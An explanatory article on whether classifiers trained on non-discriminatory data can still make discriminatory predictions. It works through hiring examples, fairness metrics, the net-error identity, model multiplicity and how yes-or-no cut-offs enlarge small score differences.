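# Can a classifier trained on non-discriminatory data still make discriminatory predictions, and why?

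## What fair data and fair predictions mean

A classifier is a rule that a computer works out from past cases and uses to give yes-or-no answers about new ones. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and employers use them to sift job applications. If the past decisions favoured men, a classifier fitted to them will probably favour men too. It can also favour men when the past records favoured nobody. The only exceptions are a classifier that makes no errors and one whose errors happen to balance across the groups. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves the first exception. Error-free predictions match the recorded outcomes, so the gap between groups, if any, is the same in both. Real classifiers make errors, and ordinary training does not ensure that those errors balance across groups.

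### A hiring example

Suppose a company has hired 200 trainees, 100 men and 100 women, and recorded after a year whether each did the job well or badly. It wants a program to identify future applicants who are likely to do well. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome, 1 for well and 0 for badly. The prediction, Ŷ, is the program's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For both, 1 is the favourable value. The features, X, are the inputs the program uses to predict. Here the only feature is an entry test result, which can be high, middle or low. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, in this case sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is favourable. Here 50 of the men and 50 of the women did well, so both base rates are 50%.

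Fifty men had a high test result and 50 a low one, while 25 women had a high result and 75 a middle one. Among trainees with a high result, 80% of both the men and the women did well. The figure was 40% for a middle result and 20% for a low one. These percentages serve as scores. A score is the estimated probability of a favourable label before anyone applies a cut-off.

Classifiers are usually trained to maximise accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. This means minimising the zero-one loss, which counts each wrong prediction as one and each right prediction as zero. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification*, the best possible classifier under this loss predicts 1 exactly where the probability of a favourable outcome is above one half. (If a bad hire cost the company more than a missed good one, the cut-off would be higher.) So the program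 selects everyone with a high result and rejects everyone else. Its decision boundary, the line between favourable and unfavourable predictions, runs between "middle" and "high".

Some of the people the classifier selects will do badly, and these are its false positives. Its false negatives are the people it rejects who would have done well. Zero-one loss counts both kinds of error equally, regardless of the person's group.

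The program is a blind classifier because it never receives the applicant's sex, whereas a group-aware classifier would have sex as an input. Blindness is a weak safeguard because other features can reveal the protected attribute. In the example, only women have middle results. In real data, each feature usually reveals less, but more features are informative. *Classification* mentions visits to the website Pinterest, each of which is only slight evidence that the user is a woman, though a whole browsing history can identify users' gender fairly well.

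### Three senses of fair data

The simplest meaning of "non-discriminatory data" is equal base rates. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) measures discrimination in a dataset as the favoured group's share of favourable labels minus the other group's share. In its example, four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants got a job, a gap of 40 percentage points. The paper measures discrimination in a classifier the same way, using predictions instead of labels, so the two figures are directly comparable. In the trainee example above, the gap in the labels is zero.

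"Non-discriminatory data" can also mean that people recorded the labels without prejudice, whatever the base rates. Arrest records are a common concern. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article about tools for predicting crime, points out that most of these tools actually predict arrest, which is a poor proxy for offending. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, describe a cruder kind of label bias, in which police officers fabricate evidence against Black pedestrians or ignore evidence against white ones. Even when the labels are accurate, base rates can differ between groups, and then even a perfect classifier selects the groups at different rates.

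A third sense requires equal base rates only among people with the same explanatory attributes, which are characteristics that may legitimately affect the decision. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, imagine a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine admits 20% of applicants of either sex, and computer science admits 40%. 800 women apply to medicine and 200 to computer science, while 200 men apply to medicine and 800 to computer science. The university therefore admits 24% of women and 36% of men, even though each programme treats the sexes equally. They compare this with the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to graduate study, although the department-level figures showed a small bias in favour of women.

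Where programmes do treat the sexes differently, one can try to split the gap in admission rates into an explainable part and a discriminatory part. In a second version of the example, the university admits 41% of men and 19% of women. Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate the gap that would remain if each programme admitted both sexes at the average of its male and female rates. They call the resulting 12 points explainable and the other 10 bad discrimination. They grant that there is no unique way to choose the corrected rates. Which attributes can explain a gap is also not a statistical question, and they leave it to the law or to experts in the field. Working hours, for example, may justify a difference in pay, but being a "husband" or a "wife" is too close to sex to justify much.

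Two groups can also have equal base rates overall but different rates within subgroups. In a table that Liu and colleagues constructed, 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes, but the rate for women is 22 percentage points higher than the rate for men in one employment sector and 24 points lower in the other. Data can therefore be fair in the first sense and unfair in the third, or the reverse. From here on, "fair labels" on its own means equal base rates.

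### Three tests of predictions

The program now chooses among 200 new applicants with the same make-up as the trainees. The last row of the table shows the average result if the company stopped using the program for women and picked 50 of them at random.

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
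| Men, by program | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, by program | 20 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| Women, by lot | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its members that the classifier predicts favourably. In symbols, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The program fails this test because its selection gap, the difference between the two groups' rates, is 25 points, though the labels had no gap. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) measures the gap a model introduces by subtracting the size of the gap in the labels from the size of the gap in the predictions. Here the introduced gap is the full 25 points.

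This difference comes from the program's errors. Among the men, ten false positives offset ten false negatives. Among the women, there are five false positives and 30 false negatives, so the program selects 25 fewer women than would do well. A group's net error is its false positives minus its false negatives, as a share of the whole group. It is zero for the men and −25% for the women. When the labels are fair, errors balance across groups if the groups' net errors are equal.

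Equalised odds is a stricter test. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it as Ŷ being independent of A given Y. For yes-or-no predictions, this means the groups have the same false positive rate (the share of people with unfavourable labels whom the classifier selects) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with favourable labels whom it rejects). A difference in either is an error-rate gap. The program fails this test too, since it rejects 60% of the women who would do well and 20% of the men who would. The paper also defines a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the people with favourable labels.

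Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because a company can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. With the lottery for women, the company passes because it selects 50% of each group. But a man who would do well has an 80% chance of being selected, while a woman who would do well has a 50% chance. They note that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few members of one group.

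Their other complaint is that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even the perfect classifier, while equalised odds does not. Fair labels remove that conflict. If both groups contain the same proportion of people who would do well, equal error rates produce equal selection rates, so any classifier with a selection gap must also have an error-rate gap.

Calibration is a test of scores, before any cut-off is applied. In each group, the share of people with a given score who have favourable labels should equal that score. The hiring program passes this test, since 80% of the men and 80% of the women it scores at 0.8 would do well, and its lower scores are just as reliable. The 30 capable women who score 0.4 are still rejected. Predictive parity is the corresponding test for yes-or-no decisions. It requires the selected people in each group to have the same rate of favourable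 labels, and likewise the rejected people. Applying a single cut-off to calibrated scores generally does not achieve this, even when the scores are the true probabilities, according to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026). The hiring program fails because 20% of the rejected men would do well, compared with 40% of the rejected women, although the rate among those selected is 80% in both groups.

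The best-known dispute over these tests concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that balanced errors and calibration generally conflict. Their version of balanced errors requires people with the same label to receive the same average score in each group. Calibrated scores can do this only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

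Fair labels satisfy the second condition, so the conflict can be avoided. Giving everyone the same score always avoids it, but such a score is useless for choosing anyone. More informative scores may still fail to avoid it. In the hiring example, base rates are equal and calibration is perfect, yet the men who would do well have an average score of 0.68 and the women who would do well have an average of 0.56.

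### Why people expected fair data to suffice

Mayson adapted the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to "bias in, bias out" and compared prediction to a mirror. If police arrested Black people more often in the past data, an accurate algorithm will predict more arrests of Black people. This is a sound account of how inequality persists, but it doesn't imply that unbiased data will produce unbiased predictions. Ashurst and colleagues point out that unfairness can arise wholly or mainly from parts of the training process other than the data.

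Even the forward reading has exceptions. Rambachan and Roth model police who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones. The data accurately record whether each search found contraband, but contain no outcomes for people the police did not search. Officers also act on behaviour that the data don't record, so the people they search carry contraband more often than others with the same recorded features, and an algorithm trained on the searches overestimates everyone's risk. More prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians less selectively, which shrinks the overestimate for that group, so greater prejudice lowers the algorithm's risk estimates for Black pedestrians. If the algorithm instead learns to predict whether officers will search someone, greater prejudice raises its predictions for Black pedestrians.

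Data mining researchers Kamiran and Calders turned the intuition into a method. *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) proposed learning unbiased models from biased training data, and their later paper describes several forms of data cleaning, which here means altering training data to remove a group gap before training a classifier. One form, called massaging, changes labels. A preliminary model ranks the people, and the method then accepts the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group and rejects an equal number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the other group, until the gap is gone. In the table of ten applicants, one swap is enough. A rejected woman whom the preliminary model put at 40% becomes a hire and an accepted man at 69% becomes a rejection, which leaves each sex with three hires out of five.

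Reweighing keeps the labels unchanged and gives some records more influence. If sex and hiring were unrelated in that table, hired women would make up 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each of their records gets a weight of 1.5. Sampling has a similar effect, but it duplicates some records and drops others.

All three methods produce fair labels in the sense of equal base rates. The expectation that fair predictions would follow rests on one sentence by Kamiran and Calders, who reason that a classifier trained on cleaned data will probably predict without discrimination, or at least with less of it. They tested this claim on uncleaned data, but later work relied on it more heavily. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) call it the fundamental assumption of such methods and observe that nobody had shown how likely this result was or how free of discrimination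 the predictions would be. They prove that a gap can remain in the predictions even after cleaning has removed all of it from the data.

### Samples and populations

Part of the difficulty is that a dataset is only a sample. If an employer hires four of five men and two of five women, the result looks lopsided, but ten applicants are too few to show much about how the employer treats applicants in general. Massaging can also reduce the gap in a sample to exactly zero without changing the gap in the population.

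Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish four quantities: the gap in the labels and the gap in the predictions, each in the sample and in the population. For the labels, they prove that the sample gap is within t of the population gap with a probability above 1 − 4·exp(−n₁n₂t²/n), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their sum. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the two gaps differ by at most ten points with a probability above 97%. With 100 of each, the formula gives no guarantee for a ten-point margin. The bound for predictions is looser because the training procedure used the same sample to choose the classifier, and it loosens further as the range of possible classifiers grows.

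More data reduces this uncertainty but does not necessarily close a gap in the predictions. The hiring program already uses the true probabilities for its population and the most accurate cut-off, so with a million trainees in the same proportions, it would still select half of the men and a quarter of the women.

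## Small counterexamples and the arithmetic of errors

A gap can arise with far less data than in the hiring example. Liu and colleagues built a data set of four people with one feature, a performance measure that is either high (1) or low (0).

| Person | Performance measure | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First man | 0 | 1 | 0 |
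| Second man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the two women and one of the two men have the favourable label, so both base rates are 50% and the label gap is 0. The model is not allowed to use sex, so it predicts from the performance measure alone. It selects one woman and no men, so the selection rates are 50% and 0% and the prediction gap is 0.5.

No other rule that uses only this measure does better. Such a rule can follow the measure, reverse it, select everyone or select nobody. Following it gives three right answers out of four, selecting everyone or nobody gives two, and reversing it gives one. The two men have the same performance measure but different labels, so any fixed rule must be wrong about one of them, and that error produces the whole gap.

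Adding sex as an input would not help. The model could then accept both men instead of rejecting both, and it would still be right about three of the four people. It would select all of the men and half of the women, a gap of 0.5 in the other direction.

Liu and colleagues also drew a larger example, in which half of the men and half of the women have the favourable outcome. The model uses a cut-off on a single feature, set to maximise accuracy. It still makes one error, predicting the unfavourable outcome for a woman who has the favourable one, so women receive fewer favourable predictions than men.

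These examples prove that training on fair labels can lead to a gap in selection rates, but they are too small to show how large the gap usually is. One error moves the selection rate by 50 percentage points in a group of two, but by only a tenth of a point in a group of 1,000.

### The net-error identity

The link between errors and gaps is a matter of counting. Take one group of n people, and let TP, FP and FN be its numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The classifier selects TP + FP people. The number with favourable labels is TP + FN. Subtracting the second number from the first removes TP and leaves FP − FN. Dividing by n gives

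selection rate − base rate = (FP − FN) / n = net error.

The same equation holds for the other group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

prediction gap − label gap = net error of group 1 − net error of group 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove this identity and call the right-hand side the classifier's error bias. The identity holds for any classifier, training method and set of features. Both gaps are signed, so a gap that favours men and a gap that favours women have opposite signs.

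When the labels are fair, the label gap is zero, so the prediction gap equals the difference in net error between the two groups. In the four-person example, the women's net error is 0 and the men's is −0.5, so the prediction gap is 0.5.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues consider people with the same features together. Suppose a share p of these people have favourable labels. If the classifier selects them all, a share 1 − p are false positives. If it rejects them all, a share p are false negatives. Their contribution to net error is therefore 1 − p or −p, multiplied by their share of the group. In the hiring example, the program selected the quarter of women who had a score of 0.8, which contributes 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. It rejected the three quarters who had a score of 0.4, which contributes 0.75 × −0.4 = −0.30. The women's net error is therefore −0.25, or −25%.

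Miscounting within a single group is a familiar problem in quantification, a field that estimates how many members of a population belong to a class. The simplest method is to run a classifier and count its positive predictions. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect classifier whose total of 1,000 is exactly right because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. But *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) concludes that the method is rarely unbiased. With fair labels, a selection gap arises when a classifier miscounts two groups by different amounts.

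Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of them with favourable labels, and the classifier makes ten errors in each group. Whether its predictions are discriminatory depends on the kind of error.

| Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | People selected | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false positives | 10 false negatives | 60 and 40 | 20 points |
| 8 false positives, 2 false negatives | 3 false positives, 7 false negatives | 56 and 46 | 10 points |
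| 5 of each | 5 of each | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 10 false positives | 10 false positives | 60 and 60 | 0 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. In the last row the errors do not cancel within either group, but both groups gain ten places, so there is still no gap between them.

As with the lottery for women, two groups can have equal selection rates but different error rates. If the classifier made five errors of each kind in group 1 and 15 of each kind in group 2, it would select 50 people from each group. Among people with favourable labels, however, it would reject 10% in group 1 and 30% in group 2.

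The identity also applies when the labels are unfair, and errors can then widen or close the original gap. In another of Liu and colleagues' drawings, one of six women and six of eight men have the favourable label, a gap of 58 percentage points. A classifier whose only error is to reject that one woman widens the gap to 75 points. A different decision boundary removes the gap by selecting three of the six women and four of the eight men. Doing so requires at least four errors among the 14 people, two in the women's favour and two against the men.

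Zhang and colleagues therefore find that neither non-discriminatory data nor balanced errors are sufficient alone. When the errors are balanced, any gap in the labels carries over into the predictions. The sum of the label gap and the error bias must stay small.

Liu and colleagues go further and state that, once a model makes errors, its gap is independent of the gap in the training data. This is too strong, because the fewer errors a classifier makes, the less its gap can differ from the gap in the labels. Their proof describes a case in which the prediction gap is supposed to be 1 whatever the labels are, but the case as printed does not give that gap. Selecting everyone in one group and nobody in the other would, but with base rates of 50%, that classifier would misclassify half of the people, no better than tossing a coin.

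### How large the gap can be

The identity also sets a limit. A group's net error is its false positives minus its false negatives, while its error rate is the two added together, so the net error can never be larger in size than the error rate. The difference between two net errors can never be larger than their sizes added together. With fair labels, therefore,

size of the prediction gap ≤ error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 2.

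The first row of the table reaches this limit, since two error rates of 10% produce a gap of 20 points. The hiring program's error rates of 20% for men and 35% for women would allow a gap of up to 55 points, but the gap is only 25 because many of the errors offset one another.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a bound for the reverse case, in which the selection rates are equal and the base rates differ. They show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Their proof goes from one group's base rate to its selection rate, then to the other group's selection rate, and finally to that group's base rate. The first and last steps can be no larger than the respective groups' error rates. If the selection rates are equal, the middle step is zero, so the other two must cover the whole difference in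 base rates. If the base rates are equal instead, the path ends where it began, so the middle step, which is the prediction gap, can be no larger than the other two combined.

When the labels are fair, a 20-point gap therefore requires an error rate of at least 10% in at least one group. This qualifies a claim by Liu and colleagues that "a small error rate can lead to large discrimination". When the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, so the gap can be at most twice the overall rate. A classifier that is 99% accurate can introduce a gap of at most two points. The error rate in the four-person example is not small, since the model is wrong about a quarter of the people and half of the men.

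A classifier trained on non-discriminatory data can have a low overall error rate and still discriminate when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose 950 men and 50 women apply for something, and half of each group have favourable labels. A classifier makes no errors about the men but rejects 20 of the 25 women it should select. Its overall error rate is 2%, but it is wrong about 40% of the women. It selects 50% of the men and 10% of the women. Zhao and Gordon also note that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large.

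With fair labels, the gap can be as large as the overall error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. In this example, that maximum is 2% divided by 5%, or 40 percentage points, and the actual gap equals it. Overall accuracy therefore gives little information about the possible gap without the group sizes. Reporting each group's error rate is better, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the two rates.

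The claim also holds if one compares selection rates by their ratio. When favourable outcomes are rare, the ratio can be large even if the rates differ by only a few percentage points. Suppose 5% of both men and women have favourable labels. The classifier is right about every man, and its only errors are missing four out of five of the women it should select. Its error rate for women is only 4%, but it selects 5% of men and 1% of women, so a man is five times as likely to be selected.

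Liu and colleagues are also right, without qualification, that a classifier with a large error rate can have no gap. For example, a classifier that selects everyone has no selection gap, however many of those people have unfavourable labels.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the gap depends on the direction of each error and the size of the group it falls in. Replacing a wrongly rejected woman with a wrongly rejected man, or a false negative with a false positive, changes the gap but not the accuracy. Training only for accuracy therefore gives no preference to the model with the smaller gap.

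The errors are therefore not random. In the hiring example, most of them concern women, for whom a middle result is weak evidence. But when several models are about equally accurate, something other than accuracy determines which one the developer gets, such as the random numbers used in training or which records happened to be in the training sample.

Researchers call this situation model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error rate is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The name comes from the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but believable accounts of one crime. The two group-aware rules for the four-person data set are a small example, since they have the same accuracy and opposite gaps.

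Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much the gap in selection rates between white and non-white people varies when a developer retrains a model. They used public data on income, employment and mortgages. For each combination of data set and method, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on random parts of each sample. The largest and smallest gaps were often about 20% apart, while the best and worst accuracies usually differed by less than 5%.

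Those figures compare extremes among a very large number of models. In eight of the nine combinations of data set and standard method, the standard deviation of the gap was only one to two points, and in the ninth it was about five. A developer who retrains once should therefore expect a modest change. Most of the benefit comes from the first 60 or so models, after which each additional model improved the best gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Hays and colleagues expect less variation in industry, where lenders may train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records. They also kept the original labels and did not equalise base rates, so the experiment measures how much the gap varies among models with similar accuracy, not how large a gap fair labels produce.

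A deliberate search can do much more than repeated training. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) start from the most accurate classifier and look for the decisions they can reverse with the least loss of accuracy. Reversing the decision about a person with score p loses |2p − 1| correct predictions on average, which is zero at a score of 0.5 and one at 0 or 1. To close a selection gap, their method rejects people just above the cut-off in the favoured group, accepts people just below it in the other group, or does some of both, whichever loses the fewest correct predictions.

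In the hiring example, reversing decisions about the women with a middle result reduces accuracy the least. Their score is 0.4, so each reversal loses 0.2 correct predictions on average. Accepting 25 more of these women would equalise the selection rates at 50%, with five fewer correct predictions out of 200, reducing accuracy from 72.5% to 70%. The program cannot distinguish between the women with middle results, so the company would have to pick the 25 at random. The company would not need to know anyone's sex, because only women have middle results.

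On real data, removing the selection gap can reduce accuracy by less. Dai and colleagues found that they could remove the whole gap while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy on a German credit data set and a large health data set. The loss was slightly more than two points on the Adult data set, which comes from the US census and records whether people earn more than $50,000. A model drawn at random from those with similar accuracy was far less fair than the fairest one. These results are an optimistic bound because the search could reverse any individual decision, including in combinations that no ordinary training procedure would produce. The search also used each person's group membership, which may not always be legal.

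Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. They measure a classifier's usefulness by its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets the relative cost of a false positive. A perfect classifier has a usefulness of 1. They prove that an equally useful classifier with no selection gap exists whenever the original's usefulness is at most

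U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with favourable and unfavourable labels. Under fair labels the difference in base rates is zero and U* is 1. No classifier is then so accurate that equal selection rates would require a less accurate one.

The theorem allows a classifier to make any decision about any person, as if it had access to the true outcomes, and under fair labels the perfect classifier has no gap in selection rates. A real classifier has only its features to work from. The hiring company cannot tell from its one test which women with middle results will do well, so it cannot equalise selection rates without losing accuracy. Accuracy and equal selection can therefore conflict even when the labels are fair, but this conflict comes from the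 limited evidence, and a better test could remove it.

Finding a better model is also harder than proving that one exists. Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether any less discriminatory classifier exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but that a firm with full information could efficiently find one close to the best. In their experiments, they trained up to 100 similar models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on new records. On the Adult data, this reduced the gap by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and about one point or less for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It also made the random forests slightly more useful and logistic regression less useful. On the German credit data, where the initial gap was tiny, they found no statistically significant reduction.

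Some of the apparent improvement in such a search is luck. Among random forests retrained on resampled Adult data, the model with the smallest gap on the first set of records also had the smallest gap on new records only 37% of the time. With the German data, the figure was below 2% for every method. A careful firm can therefore reject a model that later turns out to be the fairest.

These findings matter in US law on disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. A firm can defend a gap in selection rates by showing that its practice serves a business need. The plaintiff can then propose a less discriminatory alternative that serves the need equally well. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should consider how such an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants. Past records alone are a poor test, because someone who has them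 can nearly always construct a rule that looks more accurate and less discriminatory.

Multiplicity also affects individuals. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would accept. That person has grounds to ask why the lender used the first model. The models' accuracy limits how often this can happen. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about someone, one of them is wrong, so two that are each 90% accurate can disagree about at most 20% of people.

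In practice, models of similar accuracy may disagree about individuals much less than they could in theory. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they searched among models of similar accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. They found models that were more accurate than the existing tool and had smaller gaps. These models agreed about individual prisoners much more often than the theoretical minimum, even though they weighted the features differently.

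## How a yes-or-no cut-off enlarges small differences

A classifier makes many of its errors in the last step, when it turns a score into a yes or a no. If a person has a 51% probability of a favourable label, accepting them is wrong 49% of the time and rejecting them is wrong 51% of the time, so acceptance is the more accurate guess. At 49%, rejection is more accurate. A classifier that minimises zero-one loss therefore accepts everyone at 51% and rejects everyone at 49%, and it treats someone at 51% the same as someone at 99%.

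*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that one half is the best cut-off when the scores are probabilities and the two kinds of error cost the same. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to accept someone when accepting them has a lower expected cost than rejecting them. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one, the cut-off rises to 75%, and applicants at 74% and 76% get opposite answers.

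Under this rule, the best cut-off depends on the costs and on what each score means, but not on how many people have each score. It stays at one half even if most of one group scores just above it and most of another just below, although this clustering around the cut-off largely determines the size of the selection gap.

### The hiring-test example

Ashurst and colleagues describe a program that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether each applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Among maths graduates, 51% pass, compared with 49% of statistics graduates. Men mostly have maths degrees and women mostly have statistics degrees.

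| | Maths degree | Pass the test | Average score | Selected with a cut-off at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 50.6% | 0.506 | 80% |
| Women | 20% | 49.4% | 0.494 | 20% |

The gap between men and women is 0.012 in the labels and 0.6 in the predictions of the most accurate program, which accepts every maths graduate and rejects every statistics graduate. Each gap is the difference between the shares of men and women with a maths degree, 0.6, multiplied by the difference in success rates between maths and statistics graduates. Those success rates differ by 0.02 in the test results and by 1 in the predictions, so the cut-off makes the gap 50 times as large.

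With equal numbers of men and women, the program judges 51% of applicants correctly, so the company gains very little over accepting everybody, which would be correct for 50%. The program is equally accurate for both sexes, but it wrongly accepts 39.2% of the men and wrongly rejects 9.8%, and for women the two figures are reversed.

Ashurst and colleagues prove that if a cut-off gives two groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, the prediction gap is no larger than the label gap. The hiring-test program is far from meeting that condition, since it selects about 81% of the men who would pass and 21% of the women who would.

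Training with squared error gives a different result. If the model outputs a number q for someone with probability p, its expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. The best model therefore outputs 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics, and the gap between the average outputs for men and women stays at 0.012. Cross-entropy, another common training loss, also rewards outputting the true probability. Neither loss helps if the company then accepts everyone above 0.5, because the result is the same as under zero-one loss. (Even the scores can introduce a gap if the features leave out something that the protected attribute would reveal about the outcome.)

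The cut-off also magnifies errors in the scores. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) warns that small estimation errors can flip decisions near a threshold. Suppose the company estimates the pass rates from 400 past applicants with each degree. The chance that fewer than half of the 400 maths graduates passed is about one in three, and in that case the program would reject all future maths graduates. About one time in nine, both estimates would fall on the wrong side of one half, and the 60-point gap would favour women.

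### The part that rounding adds

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what the cut-off does to each person. Their margin complement is the yes-or-no prediction minus the score:

M = Ŷ − S,

where S is the score and Ŷ is 1 if S reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Someone who scores 0.51 and gets a yes has a margin complement of +0.49. Someone who scores 0.49 and gets a no has one of −0.49. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

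prediction gap = gap in average scores + gap in average margin complements.

In their example, a company has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants in the past, and trains a program whose only input is sex. The program rounds its scores to yes or no, so it accepts every man and refuses every woman. Two points of this 100-point gap were already in the hiring data, and rounding added the other 98. The program is group-aware and its scores are exactly right for both sexes, so neither property prevents this effect.

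Plecko and Bareinboim prove, under standard causal assumptions, that the gap in the best possible scores matches the gap in the real outcomes. This holds separately for the protected attribute's direct influence, its influence through other features, and any association from shared background causes. If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate, so its average margin complement equals its net error. The part of the gap in yes-or-no predictions that comes from rounding is therefore the difference in net error described in the previous section.

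When the labels are fair and the scores are calibrated, the entire gap in selection rates therefore comes from rounding scores to yes or no. In the earlier hiring program with high, middle and low test results, men and women both had an average score of 0.5, but the program selected 50% of the men and 25% of the women. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes more generally that groups with equal average scores can have different selection rates after a cut-off.

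The gap in selection rates can be close to 100 percentage points even when the labels are exactly fair. Suppose 102 men and 102 women apply. Among the men, 100 score 0.51 and two score 0. Among the women, 100 score 0.49 and two score 1. If the scores are accurate, 51 people in each group have favourable labels, but a cut-off at one half selects 100 of the men and two of the women. A gap that large is possible only when the evidence is very weak, and this classifier is right about only 52% of people.

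Rounding shrinks a gap when both groups are on the same side of the cut-off. If every man scored 0.9 and every woman 0.6, the program would accept everyone, and the 30-point gap in scores would not appear in the decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim call this bias amelioration. With a cut-off at one half, two groups can have equal selection rates even if their average scores differ by up to 50 points.

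Because the effect can go either way, nobody can calculate the selection gap from the score gap alone. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that no constant multiplier converts one into the other in every case. A model trained to have equal average scores may therefore still make unequal decisions. The paper's method replaces the cut-off during training with a smooth but steep curve centred on one half. The approximation to the gap in decisions improves as the curve gets steeper.

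In the examples so far, nearly everyone in a group has one of two scores. The cut-off enlarges differences less when scores are more spread out. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.6, a range of 50 points, and men's scores are spread the same way but two points higher. The share of men above the cut-off is then 4 percentage points (2/50) higher than the share of women, so the cut-off only doubles the two-point difference.

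Plecko and Bareinboim reach the same ratio in an extended version of their hiring example. A direct advantage of α in men's scores becomes an advantage of α/β in selection, where β is the width of the range. They describe the other input as whether the applicant has a PhD, but their formula works only for a qualification that varies continuously. If having a PhD raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6, the cut-off would accept everyone with a PhD and nobody without one, and a two-point advantage for men would not change who is selected.

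The split also matters for the business-necessity defence in US disparate-impact law. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions of this defence: strong business necessity, which would excuse both parts of a gap, and weak business necessity, which would excuse only the part inherited from the outcome and require the rounding part to be zero. In their hiring example, the weak version would excuse two of the 100 points. This distinction is their proposal rather than existing law, and a court that excused a difference in qualifications would still have to decide whether to excuse its enlargement too.

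### Over-predicting the commoner outcome

Rounding also makes classifiers over-predict whichever outcome is more common. If the features carry no information, everyone gets the same score, the base rate. If the base rate is 60%, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, prove that this also happens with features that carry some information. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread for people with favourable and unfavourable labels, and that the features are independent among people with the same label. D is the distance between the averages of the two kinds of people, measured in standard deviations, so a small D means weak features. If the base rate is p, the best possible classifier's selection rate exceeds it by

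1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(b + D/2) − pΦ(b − D/2), where b = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The two Φ terms are the shares the classifier rejects among people with unfavourable labels and among people with favourable labels. With a base rate of 75%, the formula gives a selection rate of 79% when D is 2, 89% when D is 1 and 99% when D is one half. These are the most accurate classifiers available, so any correction would reduce accuracy.

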